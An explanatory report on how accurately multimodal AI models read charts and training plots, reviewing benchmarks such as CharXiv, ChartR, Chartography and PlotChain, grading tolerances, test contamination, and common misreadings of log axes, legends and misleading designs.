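Suppose two training runs end with losses of 2.04 and 2.07, so the first is better. A model reads the first as 2.10 and the second correctly as 2.07. The error on the first is 0.06/2.04, or 2.9%, so both readings count as right and the model scores 100%. But an engineer who relied on these readings would keep the worse run.

If each reading may be off by up to 5%, two values can be read in the wrong order when the larger exceeds the smaller by up to about 10.5% (1.05/0.95). For example, a run with a loss of 2.04 could appear worse than one with a loss of 2.25. With a 2% tolerance, the order can still reverse when the values differ by up to about 4%. To guarantee the right order for losses of 2.04 and 2.07, each reading would have to be within 0.015 of the true value, or about 0.7%.

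In LLMZero's music theory run, a model that read the validation score of 0.67 as 0.70 would have missed the decline, but ChartQA's rule would have counted the reading as correct because it was off by only 4.5%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often accepted answers are this imprecise in *PlotGround*. They wrote 1,119 questions about figures in biology preprints and computed the true values from data that the preprints' authors had released. They scored sixteen models with tolerances of 5% and 2%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 87.5% of the time at the 5% tolerance and 73.8% at 2%, so about one in six of its accepted answers at 5% was more than 2% off. For Kimi K3, which fell from 62.5% to 38.2%, it was nearly two in five.

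The choice of tolerance changed which of two models scored higher. Qwen3.8 Max scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 at 5% (77.9% against 77.1%) but lower at 2% (57.7% against 60.2%). These figures probably overstate how well the models would read a crowded dashboard, because the questions favour large marks with space around them.

### From single answers to chains of steps

Most of these scores are the share of questions answered correctly, with each question marked separately, but a written summary of a chart usually depends on several readings. To report that one run has overtaken another, a model has to match each line to its legend entry, read both lines at two or more points, compare them and identify which run overtook the other. If this takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right only about 10%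 of the time (0.75⁸).

Real errors may not be independent. If all the mistakes fell on the same quarter of the charts, the model would get the full chain right 75% of the time. Checking whether errors cluster this way requires scoring the steps of each chain together.

*ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits each main question into 4 to 10 sub-questions. In one example, a chart shows sports participation, with soccer at 30%, basketball at 25%, baseball at 20%, tennis at 15% and swimming at 10%. The main question asks for the difference between the most popular sport and the two least popular combined, which is 30 − (15 + 10) = 5. The sub-questions ask for the five values, the two lowest sports, their total, the highest sport and its value. A model that misread soccer as 35% and tennis as 20% would also get 5, so a test that marked only the final answer would miss both errors.

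ChartR has 200 charts and 1,652 questions, counting sub-questions. Each chart also comes in four altered versions: one blurred, one with added noise, one with a watermark, and one without its printed values. An earlier project, *Unraveling the Truth* (2024), also tested models on altered chart images but did not check each step. For four of the newer models tested on ChartR, the table gives the percentage of charts on which the final answer was right and the percentage on which every step was right as well.

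| Model | Original: final answer | Original: every step | Blurred: final answer | Blurred: every step | No printed values: final answer | No printed values: every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 81.0 | 91.5 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 44.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0 | 55.5 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.5 | 22.5 | 62.0 | 29.0 | 38.0 | 7.0 |

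On the original charts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 92.8% of the individual questions correctly. Each chart had a chain of about eight questions. If errors were independent, roughly 54% of the chains would have been fully correct, but 75% were. The errors evidently clustered on certain charts, so multiplying the step accuracies gives too low an estimate here. Even so, a quarter of the chains contained a mistake, although only 7% of the individual answers were wrong.

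Chen and colleagues report that scores dropped sharply on the altered images. For these four models, the drops came mainly from removing the printed values, and blurring made little difference. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 90.5% on the original charts, but without printed values one scored 86.0% and the other 44.5%. The original scores would not have helped an overseer choose between them for reading unlabelled plots.

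Misreading values was the most common cause of errors in later steps. When the researchers gave two older models the correct values, 70% to 95% of their later mistakes in comparison and arithmetic disappeared. ChartR provides much less evidence about how well models read the shape of a curve, because questions about trends are its rarest type and appear only with line charts.

The measure pass^3 captures repeatability, which is separate from the ability to complete a chain of steps. A model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all three runs. Chen and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero so that it would give the same answer every time. At that setting, pass^3 would be almost identical to ordinary accuracy. An overseer using a chat assistant usually can't set the temperature, and may get a different reading of the same plot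 on a second try.

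## What current scores show

When CharXiv came out in 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, answered 47.1% of its reasoning questions correctly. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 answered 88.9% correctly from the image alone and 93.5% with tools that let it crop the image and run Python code on the image file. Anthropic published these figures in the model's system card, a developer's report on how it tested a new release.

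The same card covers ChartMuseum, ChartQAPro and LAB-Bench FigQA. FigQA comes from the research organisation FutureHouse and consists of questions about figures in biology papers. The table compares Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Both models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and each of their scores is an average over five runs. The human scores come from the studies that introduced the tests, and the one for ChartMuseum covers only a sample of its visual questions.

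| Test | Mythos Preview, image only | Mythos Preview, with tools | Mythos 5, image only | Mythos 5, with tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv reasoning | 86.2 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 80.5 |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | 82.4 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 90.7 | about 77 |
| ChartMuseum | 80.7 | 92.2 | 85.9 | 93.2 | 98 |
| ChartQAPro | 71.2 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 85.0 |

Most users could not have obtained Mythos 5's FigQA score because Anthropic restricts access to the model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has stronger safeguards and scored lower because its safety filters flagged biology images. Anthropic also used only 181 questions, so the 1.8 points that Mythos 5 gained from tools amount to about three questions.

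On ChartQAPro, unlike the other tests in the table, neither the newer model nor the tools made much difference, and people still lead by about 12 points. This matters to overseers because ChartQAPro is the only one of the four tests with a large set of dashboards. Cropping would help with details too small to see, so those are probably not the main obstacle. Grading may be part of the problem. Anthropic scored ChartQAPro with fixed rules, which can reject a correct answer in unexpected wording, but used another Claude model to grade CharXiv and ChartMuseum.

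### Chartography

Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, built the Chartography test because leading models were approaching the maximum score on older tests. It covers 100 specialised chart types, including survival curves from medical trials, wind roses (which show how often the wind blows from each direction) and Sankey diagrams (which show flows as bands of varying width). People who use these charts at work wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them.

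For each question, the author supplied an answer, a worked solution and a range of acceptable answers. For one question, about the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart, the answer is 100.5 cm and the grader accepts 100 to 101 cm. A 5% tolerance would have accepted about 95.5 to 105.5 cm, a range ten times as wide. For a map of wind speeds, where readers have to estimate between contour lines, Surge gives 140 to 150 mph as an example of an acceptable range.

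Models did badly on Chartography without tools at launch, when the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model scored 29.6% from the image alone and 83.0% with tools. With tools, Mythos 5 rose from 36.0% to 85.2%, and the older Opus 4.8 from 17.0% to 75.0%. Tools helped far more on Chartography than on the other tests, and Anthropic found them a more efficient way to raise the score than extra reasoning alone. Surge found that longer reasoning often preserved an early misreading instead of correcting it.

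Scores without tools then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic introduced on September 1, scored 44.8%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 73.4%, so the share of wrong answers halved in ten weeks. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists other developers' models close behind, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 71.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.4%.

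### Is chart reading nearly solved?

There is a strong case that models can read ordinary charts reliably. With tools, Mythos 5 scored above 90% on three of the four tests in the table above. It got 6.5% of CharXiv's reasoning questions wrong, about an eighth of GPT-4o's error rate two years earlier. Even without tools, it beat the human scores on CharXiv and FigQA. Surge AI thinks many of the remaining misses on older tests come from errors in the answer keys, so those scores may understate how well models read charts. Models have also improved on Chartography, which Surge designed to be hard. Most training curves are plain line charts, much closer to the figures in CharXiv than to a wind rose.

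The comparison with people is the weakest part of this case. CharXiv's human testers got about one in five reasoning questions wrong, so a model can beat them without reading charts near-perfectly. People made almost no mistakes on ChartMuseum's visual questions, which leaves models little room to beat them.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic's CharXiv and FigQA scores come from public questions, which a model may have seen in training. An overseer's charts are new, so scores on new questions are a better guide.

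### Lower scores on new questions

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write training data and tests, has extended CharXiv with its own questions. Its leaderboard gives two scores for each of four models. The leaderboard is undated, but it includes GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must be from mid-2026 or later.

| Model | Public CharXiv | Mercor's extended version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 82.7 | 11.9 |
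| Qwen3.8 Max | 94.1 | 82.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1 | 82.9 | 9.2 |

The models made 2.2 to 3.2 times as many errors on Mercor's version. GPT-5.5's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also disappeared, so small differences on the public set are a poor guide to choosing a model.

One possible explanation is that the models may have trained on the public questions and answers, or on close copies. Wang and colleagues kept the answers to part of CharXiv private, and testing the models on that part would be a good check because the same annotators wrote it under the same rules. If the four models also scored about 93% on the private set, exposure to the public answers would be an unlikely cause of the drop, whereas a score of about 83% would make it the most likely cause.

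Exposure could raise scores through memorised answers or practice on similar questions. Memorised answers probably don't explain the whole drop, because models gave a new wrong answer on Jiang and colleagues' altered charts more often than they repeated the old answer.

Mercor's questions may be harder than CharXiv's. Researchers could check by giving both sets to the same people and seeing whether they also score lower on Mercor's. They could also test the original GPT-4o, which came out before CharXiv and so cannot have trained on its answers. If GPT-4o also did much worse on Mercor's questions, exposure to CharXiv's answers could not explain its lower score.

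Faulty stored answers could also lower the scores. Muse Spark 1.1, another model on the leaderboard, scored 86.4% on Mercor's version. Unless it matched some faulty answers, at most 13.6% of the stored answers can be wrong. The four models in the table missed about 17%, so at least 3.5 points of that must be the models' own mistakes. Faulty answers could still account for most of the drop.

Experts could settle this by rechecking the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the stored answer. For the public set, Stanford AIMS Lab has published the results of 37 models on each of 5,000 questions. Questions that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong are also worth rechecking. Doing the same for Mercor's set would require the same kind of data.

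Finally, the two scores may come from different test conditions. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the models used tools for either score, and tools raised Mythos 5's CharXiv score by 4.6 points. The test it describes also includes both descriptive and reasoning questions, and a different mix of the two would change the score.

Until someone runs these checks, an overseer should plan for about 83% accuracy on unfamiliar charts of this kind, or roughly one wrong answer in six, compared with one in fifteen on the public set. If faulty reference answers turn out to explain the lower score, the overseer will only have been more careful than necessary.

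Exposure could also affect Chartography scores, since Surge has published all the tasks and models trained since then may have seen them. Fable 5.2's large gain over Fable 5.1 could come from better vision or from training on these and similar tasks. Testing both models on new questions from the same experts would help show which.

### What an average conceals

*DomainCQA* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AstroChart, a test of 1,690 questions on 482 charts from astronomy papers. Claude 3.5 wrote the questions, GPT-4o filtered them, and eight astronomers spent more than 160 hours checking them. Of the 21 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 81.3% overall, compared with 85.6% for people. Newer models have since replaced it, but its results show that an average can hide large differences in performance.

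| Kind of question | Number of questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, style, text and layout | 602 | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Single values | 130 | 98.6 | 81.2 |
| Intervals | 102 | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| Calculations | 84 | 96.5 | 56.4 |
| Patterns and relationships | 289 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Describing the chart | 302 | 70.0 | 81.1 |
| Astronomy knowledge | 181 | 39.0 | 73.7 |
| All questions | 1,690 | 85.6 | 81.3 |

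Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed people by only four points overall but by 40 on calculations. Calculations make up 5% of the test, so matching people on them would have raised its overall score by two points. The grader accepted only exact answers to these questions, but people still met that standard almost every time.

The model made up much of the difference on questions that need astronomy knowledge, where it scored nearly twice as high as the researchers. Lu and colleagues suggest that even experts know little outside their own subfields. A model can therefore match or beat experts on a chart test because it knows more, even if it reads the charts less accurately. The human figures are rough because four researchers answered only a tenth of the questions, or about 18 on astronomy knowledge and 8 on calculations.

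Skill at reading one field's charts also transferred poorly in this study. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model, MiniCPM-V2.6, on roughly 87,000 questions about astronomy charts. Its AstroChart score rose from 56.4% to 61.5%, but its CharXiv score rose only from 49.1% to 49.5%.

Average scores also hide differences between chart types. A model that scores 73% on Chartography could be getting about three quarters of the questions right on every chart type, or reading most types perfectly and failing completely on the rest. The models Surge tested at launch had some of their lowest scores on three-dimensional surface plots, and none used the projected gridlines that help people read them. On one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. A model that misses thin bands could plausibly also miss a faint line on a crowded training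 plot.

Some failures involved the rules for using a chart. One question asked for the size of a riprap apron, a bed of stones that stops water from a pipe washing away the soil. When the flow is below the range plotted for a pipe, as it was here, engineers use the lowest plotted value. None of the models applied this rule, and most extended the curve beyond the chart. Overseers who have their own rules for reading a plot, such as ignoring the first thousand steps, would be wise to put them in the prompt.

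Models also struggle with crowded charts. In a separate experiment with artificial charts that required purely visual reasoning, Tang and colleagues found that models got much worse as the charts became more complex, while people stayed accurate. The experiment was published in May 2025, so it didn't test any of the 2026 models, but it is a reason to test a newer model on crowded plots before relying on it to read them.

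### Charts in other languages

Nearly all the scores so far come from charts labelled in English. *POLYCHARTQA* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same skills in ten languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Urdu and Japanese. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each English chart into a data file and a plotting program, then to translate the text in the data file and the questions and answers. The program redrew the chart with the translated text. This produced 22,606 charts and 26,151 questions. Since the numbers and layout stay the same across versions, a lower score in Hindi than in English suggests difficulty with the language rather than a harder chart.

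Both open and closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly worse on non-English charts. The gap was widest for languages with little training data, especially those in non-Latin scripts. In one example, a model answered a question correctly on the English chart but got it wrong on the Chinese version.

The way Xu and colleagues selected questions may exaggerate the gap. They kept an English question only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both confirmed its answer on the redrawn chart. This removed English questions that such models find hard, but not questions that become hard only after translation. English scores would therefore be somewhat inflated, most of all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped filter the questions and was then tested on them.

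Training appears to narrow the gap. In the version published in July 2026, Xu and colleagues added multilingual training questions, which substantially improved models of various sizes and designs. A team with dashboards in Bengali or Urdu still cannot assume that a model's English score applies to those dashboards. If the dashboard software can switch languages, the team can give the model the same panel in both languages and compare its answers.

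## Misread axes, scales and values

When multimodal models make mistakes on technical plots, they have usually misread a number, which an average score doesn't show. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, sorted 781 errors that multimodal models made on questions with images. In 68.9% of them, the model took the wrong information from the figure. Gaps in subject knowledge accounted for 16.9% and faulty arithmetic for 6.9%. On plots of material properties, misreadings made up 85% of errors, mostly of axis values or of points partway along a curve.

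### Values without printed labels

When a bar chart has no printed values, a model has to estimate them by comparing the end of each bar with the axis. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 50 charts twice, once with printed values and once without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to fill in the data table. Its answers were off by an average of 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without. Asking for one value at a time gave similar errors (1.8% and 7.4%).

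On 200 other charts, the model produced a table with the right rows and columns 194 times. Any wrong numbers in those tables are harder to notice than a missing row would be.

Some misreadings come from snapping, in which a model reports the nearest tick instead of estimating a value between ticks. Zhang and colleagues saw this repeatedly in PlotGround, their test on figures from biology preprints. Models often read values near a tick correctly but made more mistakes between ticks. On an axis with ticks at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, a model that snaps would report both 0.67 and 0.73 as 0.70 and miss a real improvement.

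### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis with ticks at 1 and 10, a point midway between them has the value √10, or 3.16. A reader who treats the axis as linear gets 5.5, which is 74% too high. More generally, at a fraction t of the way from 1 to 10, the true value is 10^t and the linear reading is 1 + 9t, so the reading is too high by a factor of

(1 + 9t)/10^t

If a model reads a logarithmic axis as linear, the values it reads between ticks a factor of ten apart are too high. The error is zero at the ticks and largest about a third of the way from the lower tick to the upper one, where the reading is 86% too high. On a loss curve with ticks at 0.01 and 0.1, the midpoint is 0.032, but a linear reading gives 0.055, so the run looks worse than it is.

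Recent models seem to make a milder version of this mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that models generally recognise a logarithmic axis but misjudge values between its ticks. In one case, a model answered 300 when the true value was 252.59, an error of 19%. If the surrounding labelled ticks were 100 and 1,000, a linear reading would have given about 460. The model probably allowed for the logarithmic scale and then rounded to the gridline for 300.

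### Long numbers and wrong ranges

When tick values exceed 100,000, models often miscount the digits, according to He and colleagues. Dropping one zero makes a value ten times too small. Training plots can include such numbers because runs can last hundreds of thousands of steps and process billions of tokens. Labelling the axis in thousands or billions avoids the long numbers. An overseer who knows roughly how long the run was should also notice a tenfold error.

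*Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (2026) tested tick labels of up to 16 digits, written with commas, in scientific notation or as abbreviations. As one remedy, it put the tick values in the prompt in scientific notation. In one of its examples, DePlot, a model that converts plots to tables, misjudged the points on a chart whose vertical axis started below zero, as the axes of reward plots often do.

Models can also get the range of an axis wrong. In *From Charts to Code* (2025), models wrote programs to redraw charts they had seen. One model set the vertical axis to run from 0 to 3.5 instead of 0 to 4, which cut off the top of the data.

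### Two vertical axes and many panels

Some plots show two measures, such as loss on the left axis and accuracy on the right. A model has to match each line to its axis as well as to its legend entry. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) describes a chart on which InternVL2.5-8B read both lines from the left axis, then switched to the right axis for 2022. The model failed to extract a correct table from any of the paper's eight charts with two vertical axes.

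People also find these charts hard. They answered 16.1% of questions about them correctly, compared with an average of 35.5% for the 19 models Tonglet and colleagues tested. Drawing the two measures in separate panels would avoid the problem for both people and models.

*Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026) tested models on figures with different numbers of panels. GPT and Claude models became markedly worse at identifying the type of plot as the number of panels rose, while Gemini stayed accurate. Most models made more mistakes when copying vertical axis labels than horizontal ones, probably because vertical text is harder to read and because models confuse it with the labels of a nearby colour bar.

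When panels in a row share a vertical axis, the tick labels often appear only on the leftmost panel. To read the third panel, a model has to use the labels on the first, and a screenshot of the third panel alone has no scale. A model can also wrongly assume that panels share a scale. Two curves can look identical even though one panel runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 10. An engineer can prevent both problems by printing tick labels on every panel.

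### Colours and legends

A model that swaps two legend entries can read every value correctly and still report that the worse run performed better. An overseer who checks the reported numbers against the log will catch this only by also checking which run each number belongs to.

Models make similar mistakes with colour scales. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 309 wrong answers from four models on a standard chart-reading test redrawn with new data. On maps, models sometimes found the right region but matched its colour to the wrong legend interval, such as 4–6% instead of 6–8%. Scores were lowest on pie charts and stacked bars, where a reader has to use colour to identify a segment and then judge its size. Qwen3-VL, the best of the four, answered 86.4% of all questions correctly but only 66.7% on pie charts and 52.0% on stacked bars. The last two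 figures are rough because the test has only 53 questions across 12 chart types.

Some wrong answers came from comparing values incorrectly. Asked how many Asian countries had slower internet than South Korea, Claude Sonnet 4 put South Korea at about 14.5 megabits per second and then listed China, at 16.8, among the slower countries. It answered 11, but the correct number was 8.

### PlotChain

*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) measured how often models correctly read every value they need from a plot. A program generated 450 engineering plots, 30 in each of 15 families, including stress–strain curves, pump curves and frequency spectra. It drew each plot from known parameters, so it could compute the exact answers. About 40% of the plots are clean and 30% have mild disturbances such as noise. The remaining 30% have fewer gridlines and other visual aids, but a person can still read them.

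Each value has its own tolerances, chosen to reflect how precisely a person could read it. If the true value is g and the model's answer is p, the answer passes when

|p − g| ≤ τ_abs or |p − g|/|g| ≤ τ_rel

Here τ_abs is a fixed distance and τ_rel is a fraction of the true value. Meeting either condition is enough, so the rule avoids a problem with ChartQA's 5% rule, which becomes impossibly strict when the true value is near zero. A plot passes only if all its final values pass.

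Many plots also have checkpoints, which are intermediate readings scored separately. To find a filter's cutoff frequency, for example, a model has to read the height of the curve at that frequency. A model that fails the checkpoints probably misread the plot, while one that passes them but gets the final value wrong probably miscalculated.

Ravishankara ran four models in January 2026. The table shows the percentage of values and plots that passed.

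| Model | Final values | Checkpoint values | Plots with every final value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 76.9 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 68.3 | 32.4 |

GPT-4o did better on checkpoints than on final values, which suggests it often read the plot correctly but failed to finish the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 showed the reverse. A model can therefore get a final value right after missing a checkpoint, perhaps by reading the value another way, so checkpoints show only roughly where a model failed.

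Accuracy varied widely by type of plot. All four models read every value correctly on the straight-line plots for resistors. They got 72% to 90% of final values right on plots of a filter's gain against frequency, which have a logarithmic frequency axis, and 25% to 50% right on frequency spectra.

Models did worst on bandpass plots, which show a filter that lets through only a band of frequencies. They got 7% to 23% of final values right, and no model got every value right on any of these plots. The two main values are the frequency at the peak and the bandwidth, which is the distance between the two points where the curve is 3 decibels below the peak.

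Ravishankara attributes the failures to small errors that compound. Suppose the two points are at 950 and 1,050 hertz, so the bandwidth is 100. A model that reads the first 2% too low and the second 2% too high gets 931 and 1,071, a bandwidth of 140, which is 40% too large. Errors compound in the same way when a model reads the gap between training and validation loss. If the losses are 2.00 and 2.10, the same 2% errors turn a gap of 0.10 into one of about 0.18.

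Subtraction probably does not explain all the bandpass failures. If the peak and the bandwidth were the only final values, a model that always read the peak correctly would have scored at least 50%. Models must also have misread many peaks, possibly because they had to read them between the ticks of a logarithmic axis.

Newer models have since replaced all four. Results from October 2026 are better for some models, though on different plots. On PlotGround, GPT-5.6 Luna got 83.8% of answers within 5% of the true value at a cost of 0.11 cents per question. Kimi K3 got 62.5% at 8.37 cents, so a higher price does not guarantee better readings. A team could test a newer model on bandpass plots by generating new ones with known answers.

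### Extracting the whole table

He and colleagues built a larger test, ExChart-Bench, in which models recover all the data behind a chart. It has 3,600 charts with no printed values, of which 744 are real and the rest synthetic. Each model receives a table with the headings in place and fills in the numbers, 33,757 in total. The error for each value is its distance from the truth as a percentage of the largest value in the chart:

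error = |v̂ − v| / V_max × 100%

Here v̂ is the model's value, v is the true one and V_max is the largest absolute value in the chart. A table with the wrong shape counts as 100% error throughout.

This measure understates errors in the small values at the end of a loss curve. Suppose the loss starts at 10 and ends at 2.04, and a model reads the final value as 2.50. The error is 23% of the true value but counts as 4.6%, because the formula divides the error by 10. The table gives average errors, so lower is better. Radar charts plot values along spokes from a central point.

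| Model | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 3.83 | 5.56 | 4.79 | 9.24 | 13.03 | 5.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.78 | 4.35 | 2.63 | 11.58 | 28.01 | 6.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.53 | 6.43 | 5.77 | 4.59 | 8.83 | 7.49 |
| GPT-4o | 13.87 | 9.53 | 7.61 | 11.35 | 39.65 | 13.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.72 | 22.40 | 8.18 | 14.64 | 25.47 | 16.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, after training | 5.66 | 7.93 | 0.85 | 5.73 | 3.21 | 4.87 |

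These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the averages are probably out of date for the strongest models, but the kinds of mistake are still worth checking for. The most worrying pattern for an overseer occurs on line charts with a sudden spike or drop, where models tended to repeat the previous value or report a smoother curve. He and colleagues suggest that models learn to expect smooth trends during training.

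Models also overestimated small values near the centre of radar charts and made larger errors on pie slices bigger than half the circle. Zero-height bars, which appear on a dashboard when an error count is zero, often caused models to misread the values that followed them in the table.

Values later in a model's output tended to be less accurate. He and colleagues think that models estimate later values partly from the ones they have already written, which lets errors build up. *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots* (2025) also traces most inaccuracies to models continuing their own earlier text. On synthetic plots of random data, which were harder to read than published plots, its extraction method had an average error of 1% on the vertical axis and 2.9% on the horizontal axis. If that difference holds for training curves, a model may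 read the height of a spike more accurately than the step at which it occurred.

### Training a model to extract data

He and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B in two stages. First, it learned to give the position of a single point, using 40,000 images with ordinary axes and 40,000 with circular ones. Next, it learned to write out full tables from 50,000 synthetic charts. They adjusted the last four layers of the vision encoder, the adapter and a small set of added weights in the language part, which together make up about 1.7% of the model.

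The average error fell from 16.01% to 4.87%, lower than that of any larger model tested. It was 5.94% with only the second stage and 11.17% with only the first.

The trained model had two advantages in this comparison. The program that made its training charts also made the synthetic charts that make up 79% of the test. Training also taught it to produce tables of the right shape. The untrained model failed to do this for about 10% of charts, and each failure counted as 100% error.

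Line charts improved less than the average. The trained model still did worst on them, with an error of 7.93%, and skipping the first stage would have lowered this to 6.69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training, had an error of 4.35%. An overseer who mainly reads training curves would therefore have gained little from the specialised model. He et al. do not consider it reliable enough to use alone, and they built an interface that draws the extracted points over the original chart so that a person can drag any wrong ones into place.

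### Charts whose design misleads

A chart can mislead readers even when its data are correct. On training dashboards, this happens unintentionally. Plotting software usually fits the vertical axis to the data, so a rise in validation score from 0.67 to 0.70 can fill a whole panel. Results from steps 100, 500 and 5,000 may be evenly spaced along the horizontal axis, which distorts the apparent rate of change. A plot of leaderboard rank often puts 1 at the top, so the line rises as the rank number falls.

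Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 misleading charts with 17 kinds of design flaw, and on 124 sound charts. The models averaged 26.4% accuracy on the misleading charts, hardly better than the 25.6% expected from guessing and 23.8 points below their average on the sound charts. They scored 25.1% on charts with cut-off axes and 28.1% on those with inverted axes.

People have taken two of the tests that make up this collection, CALVI and CHARTOM. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

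| Charts | People | Average of 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| CALVI, sound | 80 | 52 |
| CALVI, misleading | 39 | 24 |
| CHARTOM, sound | 89 | 48 |
| CHARTOM, misleading | 49 | 22 |

People's accuracy fell by about 40 points on the misleading charts. The models' accuracy fell less, but it had less room to fall because they did badly on sound charts too. People and models also struggled with different flaws. When a chart showed values as areas, people were right 91.5% of the time and models 7.4%.

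GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 55.9% on the full set of misleading charts and 89.5% on the sound ones. It scored higher than people did on misleading charts, although the full set includes 42 real charts that those people did not see. The gap of 34 points between its two scores is close to theirs. Better chart reading raised both scores but did not remove this weakness.

On the real charts, some correct answers came from general knowledge. Tonglet and colleagues picked 22 questions that a model could answer without the chart, such as ones about well-known past events. GPT-4o answered 77% of them correctly with the image and 50% without it.

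Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) made 800 pairs of charts for *The Perils of Chart Deception*, each pair showing the same data in a sound and a misleading design. They asked ten models to rate a difference or trend on a seven-point scale. The study measured whether the rating changed between designs, not how much accuracy fell, so a model that was equally wrong about both charts would count as unaffected.

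All ten models gave significantly different answers when axes were inverted, nine when charts were stretched or squashed, and seven when axes were truncated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was least affected and mentioned the inversion on 79 of 100 inverted charts, while none of the open models mentioned it.

In a follow-up, *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings with correct answers computed from the data. Their Deception Score is the average increase in error, in scale points, from the sound chart to the misleading one. For example, if the correct rating is 3 and a model answers 4 on the sound chart and 6 on the misleading one, its error grows from 1 to 3 and the score for that pair is 2.

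An inverted axis is the design most likely to make a model report a trend backwards, but the risk depends heavily on the model. On inverted axes, GPT-4o scored 1.97 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.19, high enough for a moderate rise to be read as no trend or a fall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.18. Stretching or squashing the chart significantly affected only one of the ten models.

### Which corrections help

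Tonglet and colleagues tried six corrections on three small open models. Naming the design flaw in the prompt raised accuracy on misleading charts by at most 4.9 points, a gain that could be due to chance. This correction also requires someone to have already spotted the flaw. Adding the axis labels, a table extracted from the chart, or both to the prompt did not help significantly either, and the models still relied on the misleading image.

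Removing the image worked better. When a model extracted the table and a separate text-only model answered from it, accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points, but mistakes in the tables lowered accuracy on sound charts by roughly five to nine points. Redrawing the chart from the extracted table with standard settings gave smaller gains on misleading charts, which were significant for two of the three models, and caused no significant loss on sound charts.

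Both methods depend on the extracted table, which is least reliable for some of the worst chart designs. InternVL2.5-8B extracted a correct table from 81% of charts with cut-off axes but only 15.4% of those with inverted axes. Accuracy can also fall when a stronger model extracts the table but a weaker one answers from it. With GPT-5-mini extracting and a small text-only model answering, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on sound ones.

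Mahbub and colleagues kept the image but had the model first write a structured description of the chart, including its data and the direction and range of its axes. The prompt did not mention deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall Deception Score fell from 0.099 to 0.024 and GPT-4o's from 0.502 to 0.255, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.109 to 0.135. Flash sometimes described an axis as inverted but did not use this in its answer, and at other times it extracted the wrong values. Even with the description, GPT-4o scored 1.35 on inverted axes.

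Choosing a newer model may help more than rewording the prompt. Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 107 questions that the older GPT-4V had failed, including 25 from CALVI. GPT-5 scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher than GPT-4o. Removing the general instructions or adding a description of the chart's appearance made little difference, though the description increased GPT-5's errors on questions with numerical answers. The description left out all data values, unlike the one Mahbub and colleagues used, which may be why it did not help.

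## Invented trends, unreadable labels and false premises

A model can write fluent sentences about a chart that the image doesn't support. It writes one token at a time, and this process doesn't require checking the finished sentence against the plot. Chart descriptions often mention baselines, error bars and steady improvement, so a model may report these in a chart that has none.

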